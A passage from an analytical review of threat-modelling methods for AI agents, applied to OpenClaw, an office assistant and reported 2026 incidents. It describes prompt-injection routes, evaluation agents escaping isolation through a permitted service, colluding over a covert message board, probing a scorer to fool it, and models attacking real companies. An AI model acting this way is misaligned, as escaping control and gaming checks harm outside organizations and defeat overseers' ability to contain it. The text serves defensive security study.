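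*Phase I Research* (2026), a second MAESTRO analysis of OpenClaw from the same month, lists 10 threats and five attack chains. The threat counts may differ only because the analysts divided threats more or less finely. The chain counts probably also differ because the method gives little guidance on finding chains. OpenClaw's own documentation sorts threats by the attacker's tactic rather than by layer, following MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

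### MATRA starts from the damage

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models a developer who runs a small online booking service alone and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query the live database. The researchers drew a data-flow diagram and listed seven assets, including the database, the passwords and the customers themselves. For each asset, they estimated the damage to the business if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. They identified nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact.

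They then drew an attack tree for each outcome, with the outcome at the top and every objective the attacker must achieve below it. To steal customer records, for example, a malicious customer must both manipulate the model and get the data out. The specific routes to each objective, such as instructions hidden in an email attachment, are below it.

The researchers rate each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the controls in place. An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective, so the objective takes the rating of its likeliest route. All the objectives are necessary, so the whole outcome is only as likely as the hardest one:

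Likelihood = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes to that objective)

Risk = likelihood × impact, with low = 1, moderate = 2 and high = 3

This makes it possible to see what each control achieves.

| Outcome | Cause | Control | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Isolated container without network access | 9 | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Approved email recipients only, plus filtering of links in replies | 9 | 3 |
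| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

The container doesn't reduce the risk of theft because OpenClaw runs commands inside it but sends messages from outside it. The agent can still email the records to the attacker, so the risk from the most likely route stays high. Approving recipients and filtering links close the remaining routes and reduce the risk of theft to low. The model is still as easy to manipulate because its job requires reading customers' emails.

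The accident involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels every booking that old, which sends false notices to customers and triggers refunds. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task. The researchers' other suggestion, having a person confirm changes before they take effect, fits this task better.

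None of Huang's 39 entries covers this accident, and his L1 list contains only attacks and leaks. He also counts OpenClaw's sandbox as a defense without examining what is still possible from outside it. Every MATRA tree requires the model to misbehave, through manipulation or error, so none has a branch for another user of the same computer who opens the password files. Some of Huang's critical ratings are for that threat.

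Van hamme and colleagues base their ratings on expert judgment and report no attacks on a running system. They acknowledge that the formula may underestimate the danger when several moderate routes interact, and that they applied the method to only one single-agent system. Their trees are specific to the booking service, while Huang's list is useful to anyone who installs OpenClaw. The MATRA procedure has analysts consult existing threat catalogues when they fill in the trees, and Huang's list would be a good one to use because it is layered and tied to the code.

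### The layers in a scanner and a governance platform

Leath and Huang built the layers into TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), the code scanner that traced a user's message through their example agent. It first looks for signs of an agent, such as calls to a model, lists of tools and stored memory, and assigns them to layers. A team can run it on each proposed code change to report the threats the change adds and block the change if they are serious enough.

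A scan of an example agent took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. For another agent, the scanner produced 204 recommendations. Protecting stored data and secrets would have addressed nearly half of that agent's threats.

These numbers measure the scanner's output but not its accuracy. Leath and Huang give no rate of false alarms or missed threats and no results from another scanner on the same code. The AP2 researchers did plant 18 weaknesses to see how many their scanner would find. The headline finding, rated critical, is that the agent puts its OpenAI key in requests to an outside address. If that address is OpenAI's, sending the key is how programs normally log in to the service.

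Leath and Huang also say that every agent with access to tools has critical findings. A team that blocked all code with critical findings could therefore never release such an agent, so checking only for new threats is the practical option. TITO covers only L1 to L3 in depth and would need information from running systems to cover the other layers.

*AAGATE* uses the layers to design a system instead of searching an existing one for threats. Huang and his co-authors assign the parts of their governance platform to the seven layers to carry out the "Map" function of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The main control is a gateway that checks every outside action by an agent against company policy and logs it. The network blocks other exits. A separate monitoring agent reviews what high-risk agents plan to do, and if it raises a critical alert, the platform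 cuts off their network access.

The paper lists the gateway as a component of L7 but as a countermeasure in L3. It shows screenshots of a prototype but reports no measurements of how well the prototype contains an agent. A single exit is easier to monitor, but an agent has to break only that exit to escape. OpenAI's agents escaped through a permitted exit of this kind in July 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

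Both companies reported that agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which the company ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet but gave them an internal service for installing software packages. The agents exploited flaws in that service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

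*MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models compromised real organizations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

- In one run, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real one and read several hundred rows of its database.
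- In another, a fictional document mentioned a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package itself, and it ran on 15 outside machines.
- In the third, the model couldn't find its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into a real application.

### Huang's three seams

Huang argues that the important failures occurred in the "seams" between layers. In Anthropic's case, the machine was offline according to the prompt (L5) but online at the network layer (L4). The model (L1) had to resolve this contradiction, and the simplest explanation for a realistic environment was a good simulation. Huang concludes that "a prompt is a claim, not a control". He thinks separate reviews of the layers would have missed the danger, because one reviewer would have reported a misconfigured container and the other a factual error in a prompt.

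This underrates the infrastructure reviewer. Anyone who knew that the machine would run attacks and that it was supposed to be offline should have treated a live connection as urgent. Closing it would have prevented all three incidents, regardless of what the models inferred.

Huang's second seam is the removal of safeguards that protect every layer. Both laboratories had a good reason to switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with attacks, since the filters would have hidden the ability they wanted to measure. But Huang says they should have kept live monitoring, which doesn't interfere with the measurement. He also reports the opposite problem at Hugging Face, where commercial models refused to help analyze the attack because the defenders' requests contained attack material.

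The later findings support him on monitoring. OpenAI says its system for checking models' written reasoning for misconduct wasn't running on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. In a separate test, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

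Huang exaggerates in saying the laboratories removed L6. L6 includes access controls, and many of OpenAI's were still working, which is why the agents had to break them. Also, monitoring normally belongs to L5.

The third seam begins with the false document (L2) in Anthropic's evaluation. The agent's software acted on it (L3), and the resulting package reached a public registry (L7). To publish it, the model needed only an email address, a phone verification and a registry account. Huang recommends denying agents access to these unless the task requires it, and reserving any package names mentioned in a test. This is the clearest of his three examples because each link suggests a specific fix. But his chain leaves out L4, even though the package would not have left the test without the live connection.

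### Same layers, different causes

Huang finds failures in all seven layers for both companies, so the tags can't distinguish the two cases. He acknowledges this and distinguishes them by what went wrong in each layer.

| Company | Huang's summary | His diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | L4 exploited, L1 misaligned, L6 removed | The models looked for a way out, so better infrastructure only contains the problem |
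| Anthropic | L4 misconfigured, L5 mismatched, L1 mistaken | The models believed the prompt, so competent operations would prevent the problem |

L4 is the same in both rows, so the words "exploited" and "misconfigured" distinguish the two cases. An investigator could draw the same distinction without the layers by asking whether the barrier had been broken or had never been there. The layers still help in comparing the cases and checking that neither account leaves out the network or the monitoring.

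The diagnosis of Anthropic's models as "mistaken" is also too simple, because it fits only Mythos 5. According to Huang, Mythos 5 noticed signs that the environment was real but concluded it was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while an unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Opus 4.7's behavior looks more like the alignment failure that Huang attributes to OpenAI. Huang wants developers to train models to stop as the research model did, but one case is little evidence of how reliably a model can learn this.

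Huang recommends five checks for any agent with tools:

1. Block outgoing connections by default, and test the block before every run (L4).
2. Generate the prompt's description of the environment and the firewall's rules from the same file, so they can't disagree (L5).
3. Keep a monitor that stops a run automatically (L6).
4. Deny the agent accounts, payments and publishing unless the task needs them (L6).
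5. Make sure that fictional names don't belong to real companies, websites or packages (L7).

These checks suit Anthropic's incidents very well, and the first would have been enough. They suit OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had already restricted the network and its agents turned a permitted service into a way out during the run, so a test beforehand might have found nothing wrong. Huang's monitor would stop a run that connected to an unlisted machine, but the agents' traffic went through a listed one. His trigger for reading secrets might have caught a later stage of the attack. None of his five triggers detects contact between separate runs.

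### What the August reports changed

Huang published his analysis on 13 August. On 26 August OpenAI released its technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a report on their own investigation at OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

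The agents used the package service as a message board. They divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, while others refused to take part. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because attacking an outside system seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

Huang's account doesn't mention the message board, and he writes as if a single model had planned its escape. He could have known about the board, but not about most of the details. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI first described the board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. Two days after the talk, Willison (2026) posted a timeline based on it in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

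MAESTRO has categories that fit this behavior. Huang listed collusion under L7 in his analysis of OpenAI's Responses API, and one of the cross-layer classes in his original post covers distorted goals that spread between agents. But OpenAI had set up these runs to be independent, so an analyst who relied on that design could have skipped both. Huang rated collusion between sub-agents as a low risk in his OpenClaw analysis, although that system was much smaller. The playbook based on OWASP's guide is more useful here because it treats any data store that two agents share as a channel between them. Every run could reach the package service, and the agents found ways to leave messages in it.

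The investigators also describe a different motive from the one Huang gives. Huang says the agents went to Hugging Face because it probably had the answers to the test, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. The agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they wanted to learn how it worked and how to fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, says this was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack, though some were looking for solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions and adds that its scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the attack did not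 improve their scores.

Huang's broader point holds, because the agents did pursue the score instead of the intended task. But hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Better test design would remove impossible tasks and reward a model for reporting that it is stuck, which OpenAI is now training its models to do. Test design belongs to L5, which Huang leaves out of his short diagnosis of the OpenAI case.

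OpenAI blames weak safeguards as well as misaligned models, so its incident was partly an operations failure. Huang correctly says that monitoring of the evaluations detected nothing, but in late May an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. MAESTRO's seven layers sort the parts of a system and give an analyst little help with a warning that one team saw and another didn't act on.

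The evidence for the agents' motive is stronger than the evidence for what happened before July. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine the earlier training or the company's response, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of both.

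## Whether layers fit risks that come from combining parts

A composition risk comes from how a system's parts are combined, and it exists even when each part works as specified. To recognize one, an analyst can imagine replacing every part with a version that does exactly what its specification requires. If the harm could still happen, repairing individual parts won't prevent it, and the designers have to change how the parts fit together.

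Suppose an office worker has an assistant with three tools. One reads the files in her private folder, another fetches web pages, and the third sends messages to any address. She asks the assistant to compare a supplier's web page with the contract in her folder. The page contains an instruction, in type too small to notice, to send the contract to an outside address, and the model follows it. Each tool carries out the model's request correctly. The playbook based on OWASP's guide would put all three tool definitions in L3.

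The model's part is harder to judge, because nobody has specified which sentences in the text it reads it should obey. A model that always ignored stray instructions would stop this attack. But Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models, so designers have to treat sometimes obeying hostile text as normal behavior for a model.

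A similar leak can happen without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The assistant offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email to the user's colleagues reveals the details of the appointment.

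The label "cross-layer" describes where a failure travels, while composition risk concerns why it happens, so a threat can be both, either or neither.

| | Travels between layers | Both ends in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| A part is faulty | An intruder uses a flaw in the container system (L4) to poison a data store (L2) | A shop's program refunds an order twice (L3) |
| Every part works as specified | A courier's agent relays a stranger's comment (L7), which the shop's program saves (L2) and the model treats as policy (L1) | The file tool supplies a contract and the message tool sends it to an outsider (L3) |

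Composition risks seem to be common in agents. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), by Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, cites a study in which Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which appeared only when the agent used more than one tool. Some of those 302 may still involve a faulty tool, so the figure is an upper limit on the composition risks between tools in that sample.

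### The objection to layers

Someone who thinks layers are the wrong shape for such risks could argue as follows:

1. A walk through the layers attaches each threat to a component.
2. Some failures belong to no component.
3. So the walk misses those failures.

The claim about attachment is mostly right for MAESTRO's first two steps. Most of the 50 threats in Huang's February 2025 list involve something that an attacker compromises, copies or overloads. An analyst using the L3 list on the office assistant would ask whether a tool has a backdoor, whether it validates its input, and whether someone has tampered with a library, and could find no problem with any of these.

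The claim that some failures belong to no component is easier to dispute, because a defender of layers can always find a part to blame. They could say that the message tool should accept only approved recipients (L3), that the assistant has too many rights (L6), or that the model should have resisted (L1). Each of these diagnoses suggests a good repair. But an unrestricted message tool doesn't endanger the contract if the assistant sees only public pages, and access to the folder is much safer if the assistant can't send anything. Whether a permission is excessive depends on the other permissions. A reviewer who compared each permission separately with the worker's job would probably approve all three, since the worker needs to read contracts, look at web pages and write to suppliers.

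OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. In the example, the agent uses the worker's credential, but its action serves whoever wrote the web page.

The conclusion follows only if the walk through the layers is the whole method. It also concerns what the method prompts an analyst to look for. An experienced analyst who reaches the message tool may well ask what could go out through it, but the layers give little help with that. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on runtime defenses that is unrelated to the AAGATE governance platform, describes a compositional attack as one that spreads a harmful effect over operations that may each be legitimate. Whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the operations' order, arguments and authorization,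 none of which is recorded in a list of components under seven headings.

### What the cross-layer step can find

MAESTRO's third step, the search for cross-layer threats, most directly addresses risks that come from combining parts. MAESTRO's users cite this ability to explain why they chose it. *AAGATE* claims that STRIDE and similar methods often miss emergent and cross-layer risks, and *Securing Agentic AI* similarly criticizes OWASP's top ten for language models for dealing with isolated vulnerabilities.

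MAESTRO can describe the office leak, which crosses layers if the analyst counts the whole attack. Mudryi and colleagues, who traced a similar route through a browsing agent, conclude that analysts must treat the layers as "an interdependent stack". Huang's data leakage class also fits, because a document stored in L2 passes through L3 to someone in L7. His June 2026 article also has tags for tools that combine.

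Finding it beforehand is harder. In step 3, the analyst looks for interactions between layers, but the 21 pairs of layers don't include any layer paired with itself, so nothing in the step prompts the analyst to ask what two L3 tools can do together. The pair L1 and L3 arguably covers the case, because the contract passes through the model between the two tools. But every agent with tools has that pair, so an analyst who considered it would reach the same general warning for the office assistant as for an agent that can only look up the weather.

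The map also leaves out who calls whom, with what privileges, and which memory they share. Two offices could have the same model, private folder and three tools. In the first, one assistant has all the tools. In the second, a research assistant fetches pages and sends messages, a filing assistant reads the folder, and the two never communicate. The tools and data go under the same headings in both offices, but the web page can cause the contract to leak only in the first. If both assistants then share a store of notes, the second office is also at risk, because the filing assistant can save a summary of the contract there and the research assistant can read it and send it out.

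*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding by Khan and colleagues that when agents share memory, databases or the right to run programs, one compromised agent can repeatedly cause harm across the system, even if nobody programmed the agents to coordinate. Aviv and colleagues' AP2 scores rose when several agents used one mandate, an arrangement that a layer tag doesn't show either.

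Checking every pair would still miss some risks. Schneider and colleagues give the example of three tools that may each run in two network zones, the first in A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone permits all three, so a reviewer who checked only pairs would approve a combination that isn't allowed. The office assistant poses a similar problem, because the theft needs three capabilities and a reviewer who looked at any two might see nothing wrong. With ten tools there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so checking groups by hand soon becomes impractical.

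These points are stronger objections to Huang's six steps than to the playbook, whose full procedure includes tracing valuable data through the system. Tracing the contract would reveal the route to the message tool, but it would work equally well on a diagram without layers.

### Text that reaches the model from every layer

Huang claims that each layer hides its complexity from the layers above it. This holds only if a team can rely on another layer without knowing what happens inside it. But in an agent, one layer can change another's behavior by passing it ordinary text.

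Prompt injection works because everything the model reads gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as the software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). According to *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), anyone who can write in a field that the model reads under MCP can influence its choice of tools without changing the program's logic.

Such text can come from any layer except the model itself:

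- L2: a passage in a stored policy.
- L3: the description of a tool.
- L4: a file name or an error message from the server.
- L5: a log entry, if a monitoring agent reads the logs.
- L6: a security filter's explanation of why it refused a request.
- L7: a web page or another agent's reply.

A program can check the form of each item but can't predict what the model will do after reading it. The office assistant's web tool could pass every test run on it alone and still return the sentence that starts the theft.

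This undermines the idea that teams can secure their layers separately. It matters less if the layers are only headings, which don't need to hide anything from one another. An analyst could even use the layers to list entry points, by asking which text from each layer reaches the model and who can write it. For a small agent that would take minutes, and the 50 threats don't supply such a list.

### The case for keeping the layers

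Methods built around combinations can miss simple faults in single components. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of consumer credit applicants, and reports that internal audit, not attack testing, found the most consequential failures. The document store still contained a superseded policy, so the agents kept demanding checks that customers no longer needed. The system also logged its tool calls, but nobody could match them to cases.

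No attacker was involved and no data leaked, so someone looking for dangerous combinations would have had little reason to examine either fault. Reviewing each layer would at least have covered the document store in L2 and the logs in L5, and Huang's March 2025 list includes outdated data. This is one deployment, described by the people who worked on it, but the faults are ordinary enough to expect elsewhere.

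The same deployment shows the limits of checking each component separately. One agent retrieved documents, another reasoned about them, and a third combined the results. American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. To reconstruct those reasons, the team had to record the messages between the agents rather than focus on calls to the model.

Layers also direct analysts to infrastructure. Lazer and colleagues cite tests by He and colleagues on an agent that ran system commands. Over 75% of malicious commands succeeded without isolation, while containers, an L4 measure, blocked nearly all of them. In the office example, an analyst would check at L4 who else can log in to the machine that holds the folder, and at L5 whether the logs contain copies of the contract. Either weakness could expose the contract without any action by the model.

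The other benefits are organizational. A company can give L4 to its cloud team and L2 to its data team, with a checklist for each, and the layer names help the teams discuss a system that none of them fully understands. But dividing the work by layer leaves no one responsible for the file-and-message leak. The company would have to put someone in charge of each agent as a whole, and that person should approve every new tool, even if one team has already checked it.

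### Counting an agent's capabilities

Willison's rule needs no layers. He warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

- access to private data,
- exposure to content that an attacker could control,
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry stolen data.

The office assistant has all three, so an analyst using the rule finds the danger in about a minute. It doesn't matter that the tools share a layer, because the analyst examines the whole agent.

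Counting capabilities is safer than counting tools. Willison points to GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code, and publish changes. Connecting that server alone would give an agent the full combination. In the office, removing the message tool might not stop the theft, because a web tool can leak a contract by requesting an address that contains its text, which the site's owner can then read in the server's records.

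Delegation can also hide a capability. Under his "lethal-trifecta" tag, Willison summarizes PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions hidden in one-pixel type in an online integration guide led the agent to collect passwords and code, then send them out through a separate browser agent. When listing what an agent can do, an analyst should therefore include the capabilities of any agent it can call.

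The rule covers only data theft. It would miss a web page that tells the assistant to delete the folder, because no data leaves the system. It would also miss the risk from the calendar assistant, which has private data and email and can embarrass its user without any hostile text.

Meta's rule of two builds on Willison's and covers more kinds of harm. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

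- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

A person or another reliable check should supervise an agent that needs all three. Under the rule, the company could limit the office assistant to web pages from trusted authors, which removes A, or take away its private folder, which removes B. Or it could restrict messages to approved recipients or have the worker check each draft, which controls C. Meta also permits a one-way switch during a session, so the assistant could read the supplier's page and then lose all outside communication before it opens the contract.

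A session here means a fresh context window, the text the model can currently read. Long-term memory weakens the boundary between sessions, because an assistant could save a malicious instruction from a web page on Monday and follow it on Tuesday in a session with no web access. The analyst should treat notes derived from untrusted pages as untrusted input.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) welcomed Meta's addition of changes to state. He also summarized a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attackers who adapted to the defenses succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority were originally published with attack success rates near zero. These results are a good reason to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on a filter.

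But in a later update to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison said Meta was wrong to mark the pair A and C as safe. Even without access to private data, the office assistant could read a hostile page and send fraudulent messages to the worker's customers. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. The calendar assistant still leaks even though it satisfies the rule by having only B and C.

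### Following the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, for example as private or untrusted, carries the labels along as a program uses the data, and checks them before a sensitive action. If the contract is labeled private, the software blocks the message tool from sending anything derived from it to an outsider. The block applies whether a web page or the model's own mistake prompted the message, so this method catches both the office theft and the calendar leak. Untrusted labels can keep text on a web page from determining which file the assistant deletes.

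Deciding which labels belong on a model's output is difficult. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a basic planner gives each response the labels of every message and tool description that the model received, which is safe but may be too strict. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that combining all the labels soon leads to "label explosion", in which every item has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. After the assistant has read one contract and one web page, all its later output is labeled both private and untrusted, even when it is unrelated to either source.

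*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that conservative restrictions can stop agents from following outside documentation or releasing selected private information when they have good reason to. Researchers have proposed two ways to keep the labels narrower. Siddiqui and colleagues identify the messages that influenced a response, then have the model regenerate it from those messages alone. CaMeL, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), separates the agent's control flow from the data it handles, so outside text is less able to change what the agent does.

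Schneider and colleagues apply a simpler version to whole sets of tools. Each tool has a policy with a sensitivity level, from public through internal and confidential to restricted, along with the zones where it may run. Before a session starts, their software combines the policies of all the requested tools:

Session sensitivity = the highest sensitivity of any tool or of the starting data

Permitted zones = the zones that every tool permits

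The software rejects the set of tools if no zone is left, or if the sensitivity is confidential or higher and any tool can send data outside. The office assistant would never start if its file tool were confidential. During a session, the software raises the sensitivity whenever the agent opens something more sensitive, and it ends the session before a forbidden transfer. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that has read salary data tries to upload a file to an outside cloud service, and the software stops it.

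The test of the first stage covered 32 tools governed by 16 policies, in a strict mode and a looser one. The strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the session's highest sensitivity.

| Combination of policies | Number | Blocked, strict mode | Blocked, looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Groups of three | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages measure strictness, not accuracy. The evaluation didn't include attacks against the system or a count of the useful tasks it prevented. The email policy shows the drawback of this strictness, because neither mode lets an email tool work with a tool under any other policy. A company could set the levels more finely or split a task into smaller sessions, but an assistant that reads contracts and writes to suppliers would still need some exception.

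Labels can also get lost. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that ordinary tracking misses influence that passes through paraphrase, the model's decisions, or memory from one session to the next. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected these flows substantially better than an established method on 400 test scenarios, though they built the scenarios themselves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a checking model to compare each outgoing message with all the records the agent has read, which may let it recognize a paraphrase or a coded reference.

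A harder case is when none of the sources contains the sensitive fact. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes agents that infer private information by combining fragments from several tools while carrying out an innocent request. For example, an assistant might infer that a colleague is ill from weekly absences and taxi receipts from a clinic. If each fragment were labeled internal, information-flow tracking would give the conclusion the same label, although it should have a stricter one, and would let through an internal message about the illness.

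### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed at MIT and used in aviation and other fields. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as a way to find failures among components that are each working "as designed", which is close to the definition of composition risk. The analyst defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. From this the analyst works out which control actions could be unsafe, then what could cause each one.

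*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to a system built on language models, has a checklist of six ways in which an action can go wrong. For the office assistant's power to send messages, the checklist might produce this:

| The action is | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant never answers a supplier's question, and the offer expires |
| Incorrect | It sends the contract to an outsider |
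| Mistimed | It sends a draft before the worker has approved the price |
| In the wrong order | It quotes a price before reading the latest contract |
| Prolonged | It keeps sending reminders after the supplier has replied |
| Stopped early | It informs two suppliers of a change and leaves out the third |

The second row describes the theft. The analyst finds it by considering what a bad message would look like, without having to think of prompt injection first, and then asks what could cause such a message. Possible causes include a hostile page and a model error. A security method would usually ignore the harms in the other rows.

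Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to agents. They listed the people affected by the calendar assistant and what each one values, then turned those values into losses and the losses into requirements. Two of the requirements are to notify every attendee promptly and to keep private details out of the notifications. They rewrote the requirements as rules about the order of tool calls and the flow of data, so that software outside the model can enforce them. A rule can block, require or allow an action, or have the software ask the user.

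They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that explores every sequence of steps in a model of a system up to a chosen length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data by email. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule a meeting. The result applies only to a small model, and the researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent. It also depends on correct labels. MCP offers only optional hints about tools, so the researchers want servers to state what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output, though a malicious server could supply false labels for all three.

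The effort STPA takes limits how widely a company can use it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The analyst may also leave a part out of the diagram. An analyst who drew only the worker, the model and the tools would miss an intruder on the server, which the L4 list would help them find. MATRA also starts from harm, and Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that its attack trees can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.

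### Adding the methods to the six steps

A company can keep using MAESTRO and add any of these methods to fill a particular gap in Huang's procedure, as the office assistant example shows.

| MAESTRO step | Addition | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompose | For each agent, record who can call it, which account it uses, what memory it shares, and which of Meta's three properties it has | The worker calls it; it uses her account, keeps notes and has all three properties |
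| 2. Threats in each layer | Ask which text reaches the model and who can write it | Suppliers write web pages; colleagues can put files in the folder |
| 3. Cross-layer threats | Trace private data to every exit, and examine tools together even when they share a layer | The contract can leave by message or inside a web address |
| 4. Risk | Score the combination as one threat, in the arrangement that the company will use | One rating for the theft, as well as ratings for faults in single tools |
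| 5. Mitigation | Consider changing the combination before adding filters | Restrict recipients and web addresses |
| 6. Monitoring | Repeat the additions to steps 1 and 3 when anyone adds a tool, an account or a shared store | Review again before connecting the customer database |

Most of this takes little work, since recording the three properties takes minutes and the other additions use information the team needs to run the agent anyway. STPA takes more work, but it is worth doing for agents that can move money, delete records or affect people's health, and the analyst can limit it to those actions. Information-flow control needs software and someone to maintain the labels, so a company might start with a few of its most sensitive data stores.

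Schneider and colleagues' design makes repeat reviews easier. Adding a tool to an approved set can tighten the combined policy but never relax it, so a reviewer can concentrate on the new tool and on whether the agent can still do its job. That guarantee covers only the properties in the policies, not hostile instructions in a new tool's description, which the L3 checks should cover.

For the office assistant, allowing messages only to approved recipients would block the most direct way for data to leave. The web tool needs its own limit. Meta's example of a travel assistant suggests letting it open web addresses returned by a trusted source, but not ones the agent has composed. The worker could then compare prices and write to her suppliers as before. One supplier's contract could still go to another supplier on the approved list, so the message tool should require her approval before sending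 anything taken from the folder.
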